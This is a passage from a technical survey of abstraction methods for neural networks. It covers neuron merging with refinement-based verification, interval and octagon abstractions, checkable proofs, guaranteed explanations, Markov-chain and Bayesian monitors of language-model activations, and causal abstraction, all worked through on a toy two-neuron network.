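Many neurons fit no category because their outgoing weights have mixed signs or lead to neurons of both kinds. The program splits such a neuron into copies with the same incoming weights and divides the outgoing weights among them. Together the copies contribute exactly what the original neuron did, so the network's output stays the same. In the worst case every hidden neuron is split into four copies, which quadruples the size of the network before any neurons are merged.

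The program can then merge any two neurons in the same layer and category. Each new incoming weight is the larger of the two old ones for inc neurons and the smaller for dec neurons. Each new outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones.

To see why this works, take two inc neurons with values h1 and h2. The values they receive come from earlier ReLU neurons and are never negative, so larger incoming weights can only increase the weighted sum. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the merged neuron's value h is at least as large as h1 and h2. If their outgoing weights a and b are positive, then

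(a + b) h ≥ a h1 + b h2

The next layer's inc neurons therefore receive at least as much as before, and the output can't fall. If a and b are negative, the inequality reverses. But the weights then lead to dec neurons, and lowering the values of dec neurons raises the output. The argument for merging dec neurons is symmetrical. The program can repeat the merge until each hidden layer has at most four neurons.

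In the toy network, both hidden neurons have a positive outgoing weight and raise the score, so they belong to the same category. The merged incoming weights are max(−0.2, 0.3) = 0.3 and max(0.8, 0.6) = 0.8, and the outgoing weight is 2:

merged score = 2 ReLU(0.3 x1 + 0.8 x2) − 0.6

On (0.7, 0.1), the merged score is −0.02, which is higher than the true score of −0.33 but still negative, so it proves class B. Both weights are positive, so for x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0 and 0.1, the merged score is highest at (0.7, 0.1). Every input in that rectangle, recorded or not, therefore belongs to class B. On (0.9, 0.2), however, the merged score is 0.26 and the true score is −0.21, so the merged network can't be used to prove that this input belongs to class B.

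Merging neurons in the first hidden layer can break the guarantee, because a network's inputs can be negative. On (−1, 0), for example, the toy network scores −0.4 and the merged network −0.6. If the inputs have known lower limits, a designer can fix this by shifting the inputs until they are non-negative and adjusting the biases before the merge.

### Verifying and refining

After merging, the program alternates between verification and refinement, a loop known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. When the verifier finds an input on which the merged network exceeds c, the program checks the original network on the same input. If the original also exceeds c, the rule is false and the search ends. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program splits a merged neuron and runs the verifier again.

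The program splits the neuron whose merge most changed both an incoming weight and the neuron's value on the counterexample. Each split moves the abstract network closer to the original. At worst the program restores the original network, so if the verifier always finishes with a correct answer, the loop does too.

The rectangle with x1 between 0.6 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.2 lies entirely in class B. On the merged network, the verifier finds a counterexample at (0.9, 0.2), where the score is 0.26. The original network's score there is −0.21, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting the only merged neuron restores the original network, so the first round of verification didn't help.

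Elboher and colleagues tested the loop on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks using Marabou, a verifier that always reaches an answer given enough time. With a limit of 20 hours per query, the loop solved 58 of 90 queries and Marabou alone solved 35. On the queries both solved, the median time fell from nearly 18 hours to 17 minutes.

Of 900 queries about robustness to small input changes, the loop solved 805 and Marabou alone solved 893. But on the queries that both solved, the loop's median time was 0.026 seconds, against 15 seconds for Marabou alone.

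The abstract networks were sometimes larger than the originals. In the first comparison, those that settled a query averaged 385 neurons, against 310 in the originals, because of the initial splitting. Elboher and colleagues suggest that they were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. In the robustness test, the corresponding average was 104. Merging as far as possible at the start almost always worked better than a more cautious first abstraction, which the researchers had not expected. This may be because Marabou solves very coarse networks quickly.

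### What later versions fix

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) show in *Abstraction and Refinement* that sorting neurons into inc and dec is enough, so the initial growth at most doubles the network's size. They also add a second way to remove a neuron, which they call freezing. Freezing replaces an inc neuron with the highest value it could take on the permitted inputs, or a dec neuron with the lowest, and adds this constant's effect to the next layer's biases.

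Freezing succeeds on the toy rectangle where merging failed. On this rectangle, h1 is at most 0.04, so the frozen network's score is h2 + 0.04 − 0.6. Since h2 is at most 0.39, the score is at most −0.17, and one hidden neuron is enough to prove class B for the whole rectangle.

Liu and colleagues' tool solved 886 of 900 ACAS Xu queries within an hour each at the largest input changes they tested, while two versions of the 2019 method solved 327 and 233. The new tool's abstract networks had 229 hidden neurons on average. The older versions produced networks with averages of 884 and 684, far more than the 300 in the original networks. On a larger digit-recognition network, the new tool solved 20 of the 25 hardest queries, while Marabou alone solved 7. On the easiest queries, the new tool was slower, averaging 100 seconds compared with 60 for Marabou alone.

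*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* describes how a verifier can reuse work that it would otherwise discard after each refinement. The verifier, Marabou, explores cases in which particular ReLU neurons are on or off. Suppose it finds no violation in the abstract network when a merged inc neuron is on. After refinement splits that neuron in two, Marabou can skip the case in which both restored neurons are on, because the merged neuron would then have been on too. This shortcut is valid only if the two searches otherwise match closely enough. In a test on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, it reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. Record-keeping took nearly 10% of the running time, and the method requires changes to the verifier.

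Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, try to prevent spurious counterexamples by changing the rule along with the network. They compute L, a lower bound on the abstract network's output over the permitted inputs, and U, an upper bound on the original's. If L is above U, merging has raised every output by at least L − U, so the limit for the abstract network can safely rise from c to c + L − U. Their tool finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the 2019 method, but it finished fewer than that method on one of the four groups of networks.

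The raised limit itself probably does not explain this gain. The abstract network's output is at least L everywhere, so it can stay within the new limit only if L ≤ c + L − U, which means U ≤ c. But U ≤ c already proves the rule for the original, without an abstract network. In Cohen and colleagues' worked example, the limit is 800 and they calculate that the original's output is at most 714, which is enough to settle the query.

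### Weights that are ranges

The maximum rule bounds the score only from above. Interval neural networks, which Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal introduced in 2019, bound it from both sides by giving the merged neuron a range for each weight. In the toy network, these ranges are [−0.2, 0.3] for x1 and [0.6, 0.8] for x2. The outgoing weight is the range of the old outgoing weights multiplied by the number of merged neurons, which here is exactly 2.

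On (0.5, 0.5), the merged neuron's weighted sum lies between −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55. Doubling these values and subtracting 0.6 gives a score in [−0.2, 0.5]. This range contains the true score, 0.15, but doesn't determine the class because it includes both negative and positive scores. The method needs no sorting into categories and also works for negative inputs. On (−1, 0) it gives [−0.6, −0.2], which contains the true score, −0.4.

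The range always contains the true score because the merged neuron can take the average value of the neurons it replaces. On (0.5, 0.5) that average is (0.3 + 0.45)/2 = 0.375. Weights of 0.05 and 0.7, which lie within the two ranges, produce this value, and the true score is 2 × 0.375 − 0.6 = 0.15.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, establish which activation functions allow this argument. They prove that two conditions are sufficient:

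- The average of the function's values at several points must also be its value somewhere between the lowest and highest of those points. Every continuous function satisfies this, but a function that jumps at a threshold may not.
- The function's values must never be negative.

ReLU and the S-shaped sigmoid function meet both conditions. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, fails the second. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, a network with one input x has two hidden neurons that receive x and −x. The first output is the sum of the two hidden values, and the other two outputs are the hidden values themselves. If the activation function halves negative numbers, the input 1 gives hidden values of 1 and −0.5, and outputs of 0.5, 1 and −0.5. After the merge there is only one hidden value, and none of its outgoing weights can be negative. The outputs therefore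 can't have opposite signs, so no choice of weights reproduces the original outputs.

They prove that every activation function with both positive and negative values fails in this way on some network. For such functions, they add a constant that raises the values above zero, then cancel its effect in the next layer. This works if the permitted inputs have known limits, and needs at most one extra neuron per layer. For tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, the constant is 1.

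Sotoudeh and Thakur also replace the ranges with more precise descriptions of the weights. Separate ranges let the merged toy neuron combine a weight of 0.3 for x1 with 0.8 for x2, a total of 1.1, although the two original neurons' weights total only 0.6 and 0.9. An octagon excludes that combination because it also limits the sums and differences of pairs of weights. On the input (0.5, 0.5), it narrows the score from [−0.2, 0.5] to [0, 0.3]. Their soundness theorem covers ranges, octagons and general polyhedra, but the paper is theoretical and leaves open whether the extra precision is worth the extra computation.

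### Proofs that a second program can check

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) presents a different merging rule, which two studies from 2025 build on. Their program calculates each neuron's range over all permitted inputs, whereas a box monitor uses only recorded ones, and groups neurons with similar ranges. It then removes the grouped neurons, multiplies their ranges by their outgoing weights, and adds the results to the next layer's biases, which become ranges too. The rule works with any activation function that acts on each neuron separately. It also suits convolutional networks, which process images, because neurons for neighbouring pixels often have similar values.

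On the toy rectangle, h1 lies in [0, 0.04], so removing it leaves a score between h2 − 0.6 and h2 − 0.56. The result resembles freezing, but it bounds the score from below as well as above.

Elboher and colleagues use this rule in their 2025 work on checkable proofs. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the counterexample, but confirming that no violation exists is much harder. Marabou can record a proof that none exists as a tree of cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A smaller network should therefore have a much shorter proof. But existing proof-producing verifiers don't support abstraction, so nothing certifies the step from the abstract network back to the original.

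The solution is to prove that step separately, one layer at a time. A checking program receives both networks and confirms, for each merge, that the abstract network's remaining weights match the original's and that the new bias ranges equal the removed neurons' ranges multiplied by their outgoing weights. Because the checker doesn't have to decide which neurons to merge, it can be a simple program that uses exact arithmetic and is designed for reliability rather than speed.

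For the toy rectangle, the checker would recalculate the upper limit of h1 as −0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 and confirm that the new bias range includes it. The second proof would show that h2 − 0.56 never exceeds 0, because h2 ≤ 0.39.

Marabou normally takes a single number for each bias. The researchers propose either writing a bias range as two inequalities or adding an input variable that can take any value in the range. They also save work by first running the verifier without recording a proof. The program generates the two proofs only if the verifier finds no violation. If it can't produce one of them, it refines the abstract network and tries again.

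An error in the paper's example shows why independent checking is useful. When the program removes three neurons, their combined contribution to the output lies in [−0.55, −0.45]. The remaining two neurons contribute −5 × [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2]. Elboher and colleagues give the total as [−0.05, 0.45], but the correct sum is [−0.25, 0.65]. A range that is too narrow is dangerous because it can make a false rule appear proved. The paper describes work in progress and doesn't measure the size of the proofs or the time needed to check them, so the expected savings remain a prediction.

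### Explanations with a guarantee

The other study, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025), uses abstraction to explain individual answers. A sufficient explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantees the predicted class stays the same if those features keep their values and the others vary within a chosen distance. The explanation is minimal if removing any one feature would break this guarantee, although a different explanation might have fewer features.

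The standard way to find a set of features sufficient for a prediction starts with all the features and tries to drop each in turn. A verifier checks whether the rest are still sufficient, so a digit image with 784 pixels needs 784 queries. Bassan and colleagues run these queries on an abstract network that outputs a range for each class's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is at least as high as every other class's highest, the remaining features are sufficient for the original network too. If the check fails, the program tests the counterexample on the original network. It keeps the feature if the counterexample is real and refines the abstract network if it is spurious.

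The toy input (0.9, 0.2) belongs to class B, and each feature may vary by up to 0.2. To test whether x1 can be dropped, the program fixes x2 at 0.2 and lets x1 range from 0.7 to 1.1. Then h1 lies in [0, 0.02] and h2 is at most 0.45. An abstract network without h1 therefore scores at most 0.45 + 0.02 − 0.6 = −0.13, which proves that x2 alone is sufficient. If x2 may vary as well, the verifier can return (1.1, 0.4), where the original network scores 0.07. This is a real change of class, so x2 must stay and is the whole explanation.

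Bassan and colleagues compared this search with the standard one on three image data sets. Given enough time, both produce the same explanation. The table shows the average explanation size when the search stopped at its time limit, which was 100 seconds for MNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Data set | Average time, standard | Average time, abstraction | Features left at limit, standard | Features left at limit, abstraction |
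|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

Abstraction reduced the average time by 41%, 36% and 56%. Most of the decisions about features came from the smaller abstract networks. A user can also stop early, because every intermediate explanation is sufficient, even if it isn't minimal.

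Gradual refinement helped more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, refinement left 204 features at the time limit, while the best abstract network of fixed size, which kept 50% of the neurons, left 286. On CIFAR-10, refinement left 308 features, and fixed networks that kept 70% or 90% of the neurons left about 311.

Bassan and colleagues also tested two methods, Anchors and SIS, that look for sufficient features by sampling, without proving that they are sufficient. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25% of the MNIST images, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. SIS did no better on any data set, and on MNIST it took 323 seconds, longer than the search with a guarantee. Finding a guaranteed explanation is still slow for larger inputs, taking nearly three hours on average for a traffic sign even with abstraction.

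## Probabilistic abstraction: Bayesian networks and Markov chains

A stored set of on-off patterns records only which patterns have occurred. Researchers who favour probabilistic abstraction store probabilities as well, because they argue that analysis often requires knowing how often a pattern occurs, which answer usually accompanies it and, for networks that process sequences, what tends to follow it.

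In the toy network, the pattern 11 occurs for six of the nine inputs, and four of those six belong to class A, so the estimated probability of class A given 11 is 4/6, or 67%. The pattern 01 occurs for the other three inputs, all in class B, so the estimate for class A given 01 is 0/3. The Boolean monitor discards these counts and accepts 11 for either class. The counts show that 11 is only weak evidence for class A, since it raises the probability from 44% (four inputs in nine) to 67%.

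### Bayesian networks over hidden features

*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to several layers at once. The method has three steps:

1. For each chosen layer, the program collects the neurons' weighted sums on the training data, before the activation function. It then reduces them to a few features, each a weighted combination of neurons. One way to find them is principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the combinations that vary most across the data.
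2. It divides each feature's range into intervals, for example of equal width or with equal numbers of training inputs. A designer can add an open-ended interval on each side for values beyond the recorded range.
3. For each feature in the first chosen layer, it records how often each interval occurs. For each later feature, it records how often each interval occurs given every combination of intervals in the layer before.

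The result is a Bayesian network, with an arrow from every feature to every feature in the next layer.

For the toy network, we can treat each hidden neuron as a feature and split its recorded range in half. The weighted sum of h1 runs from −0.08 to 0.52, so the cut is at 0.22, and the cut for h2 is at 0.39. Four of the nine inputs are in the upper half for h1 and five for h2. Four inputs are in the upper half for both, and the class is A for all four. The unusual input (3, 0.1) has weighted sums of −0.52 and 0.96, both outside the recorded ranges. They fall in open-ended intervals with probability 0, so a monitor would flag the input as an outlier.

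Berthier and colleagues prove that every input used to build the Bayesian network has a probability above 0, so the network covers all of that data, as Boolean and box monitors do. The probabilities can still be inaccurate. No arrows connect features in the same layer, so the Bayesian network treats the features of its first layer as independent. In the toy example, h1 is never in its upper half while h2 is in its lower half in any of the nine inputs, but the network gives this combination a probability of 4/9 × 4/9, or about 20%. PCA reduces this problem because its features are uncorrelated on the training data, but uncorrelated features can still depend on each other.

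Berthier and colleagues propose using the Bayesian network to find which features are likely for a given class, flag outliers, or re-estimate the tables on new data to see whether the inputs have changed. Their experiments cover only one further use, measuring and improving a set of test inputs. The simplest measure, feature coverage, is the average share of intervals that the test inputs reach. With the open-ended intervals, the nine inputs reach two of the four intervals for each hidden neuron of the toy network, so coverage of the hidden layer is 50%. A second measure counts the combinations of intervals in neighbouring layers.

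To raise coverage, their tool picks an interval that the tests rarely or never reach. It finds the test input whose feature value is closest to that interval, then solves a set of linear constraints to find the most similar input whose feature value should fall inside it. If the target is a weighted sum below −0.08 for h1, the closest toy input is (0.8, 0.1), and changing it to (0.81, 0.09) gives −0.09. If a small change like this also changes the network's answer, the new input is an adversarial example.

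Berthier and colleagues tested the tool on two small digit-recognition networks, each with a convolutional layer followed by layers of 42 and 10 neurons. For feature coverage, they report 360 runs, each of which started from 10, 100 or 1,000 images and made up to 100 attempts. Between 10% and 60% of the attempts produced a new test image. Coverage rose in jumps, often stayed level for long stretches, and was not correlated with the number of new images. Most adversarial examples appeared within the first 30 to 40 attempts. They came mostly from runs that used open-ended intervals, which suggests that values just beyond the recorded range are a good place to look for errors.

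The constraints only approximate the network, so new images often missed their target interval. Berthier and colleagues conclude that their coverage measures are too coarse to detect small improvements. The tables also grow exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with five intervals each have about 9.8 million combinations, and MNIST's 60,000 training images can cover at most 60,000 of them.

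### Markov chains for networks that process sequences

A Markov chain adds the order of events. Its probabilities come from counting moves between states:

P(next state is t, given s) = moves from s to t / all moves out of s

The toy network has no memory, but suppose it receives the nine inputs in the order of the table, as successive sensor readings. The pattern is 11 six times and then 01 three times. Five of the six transitions from 11 lead back to 11, so the chain stays there with probability 5/6 and moves to 01 with probability 1/6. Both transitions from 01 lead back to 01, so the chain can never leave that state, but only because the data end there.

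A Markov chain assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which is called the Markov property. Grouping activations into states can break this property. In the toy sequence, the pattern 11 covers four class A inputs and two class B inputs. None of the class A inputs is followed by 01, but one of the class B inputs is. The chain's probability of 1/6 for moving from 11 to 01 therefore averages over two classes that the pattern doesn't distinguish.

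*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) builds Markov chains for language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Llama-7b computes 131,072 hidden values for each token. LUNA first reduces these with PCA, then divides the results into states using either a grid or clustering. The grid method keeps 3 to 10 components and cuts each into 5 to 15 intervals, which can produce more than ten billion states, most of them empty. The clustering method keeps 512 to 2,048 components and produces 200 to 600 states. LUNA then counts the moves between states.

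LUNA can also fit a hidden Markov model, which treats the states from the grid or clustering as observations produced by hidden states, which can't be observed directly. The Baum-Welch algorithm alternates between estimating which hidden states produced the observations and updating the model's probabilities to fit those estimates.

To detect false answers, LUNA scores each state by the average truthfulness of the answers in which it occurred, then scores a new answer by averaging the scores of the states it passes through. In one example, a model wrongly answered that water vapour is denser than air. The answer scored 0.04, and its path reached an abnormal state at the word "denser". To detect unusual or adversarial inputs, LUNA instead averages the probabilities of the transitions between states, since rare transitions suggest unfamiliar text.

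Song and colleagues tried 180 configurations on three models. The table shows how many configurations gave significantly different transition probabilities for normal and abnormal cases, and how well those configurations detected abnormal cases. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Model | Significant configurations | Mean AUC | Best AUC |
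|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial text | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial text | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Wrong code (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
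| Wrong code summary (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Wrong code summary (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The chains clearly contain some information about abnormal behaviour, but a typical configuration was a weak detector. The highest figure, 0.90, is the best of many configurations on a data set with only 164 problems, so luck may account for part of it. The five best configurations for every task were plain Markov chains, so the second level of the hidden Markov model didn't help. Song and colleagues discuss two other activation-based detectors but don't compare the chains with them, so it is unclear whether a chain detects more than a simple classifier would.

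They also calculated twelve quality measures for each chain, to help designers choose a configuration. Six describe the chain, such as how many new states appear in test data and how easily a small change moves a hidden vector to another state. The other six describe the scores attached to states. Preciseness, which measures how closely the states' scores match the true ones, was the most reliable guide. Its correlation with AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00, which is unsurprising because a detector should work better when its scores are accurate. Most other measures correlated positively with AUC on some tasks and negatively on others.

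Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, argue that LUNA needs too many states because it tries to model everything in the hidden layers, so they preserve only information related to safety. Their program runs safe and harmful examples through a language model, takes the values from its middle layer, and uses PCA to find 8 to 64 directions that separate the two groups. It then clusters the values along these directions into states and assigns safety scores to the states and the transitions between them. The average AUC was 0.975 for prompts and 0.985 for whole conversations.

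These figures aren't directly comparable with LUNA's because the tasks differ. The example prompts also differ greatly from each other. One is a request for the three primary colours, and another is a request for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. Much of the detection may therefore come from the chosen directions, and the chain may add little.

Two studies from 2026 apply Markov chains to behaviour instead of activations and examine the Markov property more closely. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) assigns each turn of a conversation one of two states, depending on whether a behaviour such as hallucination or refusal is present. It compares how likely the behaviour is after a turn that had it and after a turn that didn't. A difference shows that the previous turn matters. To test whether earlier turns matter too, the study also fits higher-order chains, in which the next state can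 depend on several previous ones.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits Markov chains to logs of AI agents, grouping their steps under labels such as "plan" and "tool result". It treats a chain as usable only if tests support both the number of past steps it uses and its overall fit to the logs. None of LUNA's twelve quality measures directly tests the Markov property, but some of its grid configurations relax this assumption by combining two or three successive states into one.

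### Chains built from a model's own probabilities

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build a Markov chain in which each state is the entire text generated so far. The current state therefore contains the whole history, and the Markov property holds exactly rather than approximately. The model supplies the next-token probabilities, so they don't have to be estimated from data.

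The difficulty is that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. The program therefore drops any token with a probability below 0.5% and any path whose total probability falls below 0.01%, and stops after 20 tokens. It records how much probability it has removed. A separate program, PRISM, then calculates the probability that the remaining paths satisfy a rule. For a rule about completed outputs,

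P(kept) ≤ P(true) ≤ P(kept) + P(dropped) + P(cut off)

Here P(kept) is the probability of satisfying the rule on the kept paths, P(true) is the model's actual probability of satisfying it, and the last two terms are the probabilities removed by the thresholds and by the length limit. P(true) reaches the upper bound if every removed path satisfies the rule. For example, if P(kept) is 0.90 and the removed paths have a total probability of 0.06, P(true) lies between 0.90 and 0.96. The program can narrow this interval by restoring the removed branches with the highest probability.

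The researchers first tested a small language model that plans how to manufacture a part, using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. When trained on at least 15% of the data, the model gave the correct plan for every test part if it always chose the most likely token. Sampling tokens at random can still produce other plans. For the version trained on 70% of the data, the average probability of a valid plan was between 0.974 and 1.

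They also checked whether manufacturing steps came in the right order. The version trained on 10% of the data was 99.7% accurate, but the chains could guarantee a 90% chance of correct order for only 25% of the test parts. That share rose to 97% with 30% of the data and to 100% with half of it. The shortfall came from paths that the program had removed without checking. None of the paths it kept had a wrong order in versions trained on at least 10% of the data, so the low figure doesn't mean that the model often gets the order wrong.

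Restoring branches helped most when the model's predictions were already fairly certain. After five rounds on a sample of 50 parts, the median removed probability fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the model trained on 30% of the data, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the one trained on 1%.

A second test used a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas as text. Its chains had 13,150 states on average and took almost nine minutes per prompt to build and check, compared with less than a second for the planning model. For 110 of the 200 prompts, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, completed formulas had an average probability of 0.25, and about two-thirds of that probability belonged to invalid molecules. The remaining 0.75 belonged to paths that the program had removed or rejected. The results therefore show that the model often produces invalid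 molecules, but they don't rule out valid ones for the 110 prompts whose chains contained none.

A LUNA chain summarises many texts, so a monitor can apply it to a new text. Spieker and colleagues instead build a new chain for each prompt, and they recommend their method for choosing a model and its settings before deployment, not for monitoring the model afterwards.

### Following a distribution through the layers

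A verifier that uses abstract interpretation propagates a set of possible values through a network, as with the box for the toy network. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2024) instead propagate a probability distribution to find where most inputs go, whereas the usual method must allow for the worst case.

For a layer f, the simplified calculation is

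f# = A′ f G

From right to left, G spreads each group's probability over the individual values in the group, f moves those values through the layer, and A′ adds up the probabilities in each group of outputs. G is the Moore-Penrose pseudo-inverse of the grouping step. It is the closest available substitute for a true inverse, which doesn't exist because grouping loses information.

In the first example, two inputs each take integer values from −3 to 3 with equal probability, and two hidden neurons each compute ReLU(x1 + x2). If we group values only by sign, each input is negative with probability 3/7, zero with probability 1/7 and positive with probability 3/7. The calculation gives the exact probabilities for the hidden neurons, 4/7 that both are off and 3/7 that both are on.

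It is exact because the inputs are evenly spread within each group, which is the assumption built into G. Suppose each input were either −3 or 1, with equal probability. The neurons would be on only when both inputs are 1, which has a probability of 25%. But if we know only the signs and spread the probability evenly over the whole numbers from −3 to 3, the calculation gives 42%. The answer is an estimate that can be too high or too low, so it can't replace the sound bounds of ordinary abstract interpretation.

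Zhang and Wiklicky also applied the method to a digit network with 887,530 parameters. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, which gives far too many combinations to list. They therefore divided the image into 16 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and made each block all dark or all bright, leaving 2^16 = 65,536 possible images. They found, for example, that a bright top-left corner made the network more likely to output 3. The network is much larger than the toy examples, but the reduced images look little like handwriting, and the experiment does not measure how closely the resulting probabilities match those for real digits.

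Their companion paper, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, proposes two alternatives to the grid. One describes the distribution with a formula, such as a sum of bell curves, and transforms the formula at each layer. This requires each layer to have an inverse. The layer in their example, which computes 2x + 1, has one, but ReLU does not because it turns every negative number into zero.

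The other alternative groups inputs into clusters and sends only each cluster's centre through the network. In the toy data, the centre of the five class B inputs is (0.74, 0.16), where h1 is off, so a calculation using only the centre would treat h1 as off for all five inputs, although it is on for two of them. The companion paper demonstrates both alternatives only on layers without ReLU and with one or two inputs, and leaves trained networks to future work.

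### How the cuts and the data affect the probabilities

Most of these methods divide continuous values into groups, and the probabilities depend on the grouping. In the toy network, changing each neuron's threshold from 0 to the neuron's average value raises the probability of class A given 11 from 4/6 to 4/4, because only class A inputs then produce 11. Both figures are correct, but they describe different groups of inputs.

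A more detailed abstraction isn't always better. Song and colleagues found that keeping more PCA components usually reduced the share of unseen states in test data, but made it easier for a small change to move a hidden vector into another state. Finer divisions also leave fewer examples in each group. One can avoid groups by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the activation vectors and using the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a new vector lies from the centre. This removes the need to choose where to divide the vectors, but assumes that they follow a Gaussian distribution.

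Small counts make the estimates uncertain. Even if the true probability of class A given 01 were 63%, three random inputs with that pattern would all belong to class B about one time in twenty. The estimate of 0/3 is therefore weak evidence that class A never occurs with this pattern. In fact, the input (3, 0.1) produces 01 and belongs to class A.

The probability of a class given a pattern depends on the source of the inputs as well as on the network. If x1 and x2 are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the pattern 01 always means class B. If they are evenly spread between 0 and 3, the same pattern in the same network means class A in 70% of cases. More data would therefore give the right probability only if they came from the right source.

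Spieker and colleagues avoid this problem for a single prompt because they read the probabilities from the model. The choice of inputs matters again when they report the share of inputs that satisfy a rule. The planning model has only 7,840 possible parts, so they could test a large portion of them. They report no such share for the 200 chemical prompts, which were not a random sample.

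## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

A probability table records which activations and answers occur together, but not whether one causes the other. In the toy data, every input with h2 above 0.42 belongs to class A, but this doesn't show whether raising h2 would move an input into class A. Researchers who favour causal abstraction want a smaller model that predicts the effects of such changes. They hold that the model explains a network only if changing one of the model's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

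### A network as a set of equations

To compare the network with the smaller model, researchers write both as structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

The toy network already has this form. Setting h1 to 0 on the input (0.5, 0.5) leaves h2 at 0.45, so the score falls from 0.15 to −0.15 and the answer changes from A to B. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that researchers can measure and change every part of a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

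The smaller model can be the earlier rule "class A when x2 is above 0.4". It needs an intermediate variable, C, to have something to compare with the hidden neurons:

C = A if x2 > 0.4, and B otherwise

answer = C

The hypothesis to test is that h1 carries C.

### When one causal model abstracts another

A summary variable can be well defined and still be useless for predicting the effects of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol. Past diet experiments on how it affects heart disease produced conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types with opposite effects, so two diets can raise the total equally and change the risk in opposite directions. The sum h1 + h2 in the toy network doesn't have this problem, because the score depends only on that sum.

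Their definition of an exact transformation rules out summaries like total cholesterol. It uses two maps. One, τ, translates states of the detailed model into states of the smaller one, and the other, ω, translates interventions. The smaller model H is an exact transformation of the detailed model L if, for every allowed intervention i on L,

τ(P_L^do(i)) = P_H^do(ω(i))

where P^do(i) is the probability distribution over a model's states after the intervention. One can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the smaller model, and both routes must lead to the same distribution. Every intervention on H must also have at least one counterpart on L. If one intervention on L extends another by fixing more variables, their translations must stand in the same relation.

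Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too permissive. Any two models, however unrelated, are exact transformations of each other if each has a single possible starting condition and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. The freedom to choose ω is also a problem. In one example, X1 determines X2 in the first model but has no effect on it in the second. The first model allows interventions only on X1, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Under those restrictions the two models behave alike, so each counts as an abstraction of the other.

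Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of stricter definitions:

- In a τ-abstraction, τ must reach every state of H, and it also fixes the translation of interventions. An intervention on L corresponds to setting Y to y in H only if τ turns the L-states it permits into exactly the H-states in which Y is y. The two models must then agree from every starting condition u: τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)), where τ_U translates the starting conditions and ω_τ is the translation of interventions that τ fixes.
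- A strong τ-abstraction must also allow every possible intervention on H.
- A constructive abstraction is a strong one in which each variable of H has its own group of variables in L. If Π1 to Πn are these groups, then τ = (π1, …, πn), where each πj calculates one high-level variable from the values in Πj alone. A further group holds the variables that H ignores.

Kinetic and potential energy illustrate the first of these. An object's velocity, height and mass determine both energies, but setting the mass alone does not correspond to any single intervention on the energies, because its effect on them depends on the velocity and height. If such interventions are forbidden, the energies form a τ-abstraction, but not a strong one.

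Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is also constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. These examples count against the conjecture unless the technical conditions exclude them.

Most work on neural networks starts from constructive abstraction. It requires groups of neurons, which are easy to intervene on, and the smaller model can have far fewer arrows than the network. In the toy hypothesis, the group for C contains only h1, and h2 is ignored. The map π sends h1 values of 0.30 or more to A and values of 0.04 or less to B.

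### Swapping activations between inputs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* turns the definition into an experimental procedure:

1. Propose an algorithm that might explain the network, and write it as a causal model.
2. Align each of its variables with a group of neurons.
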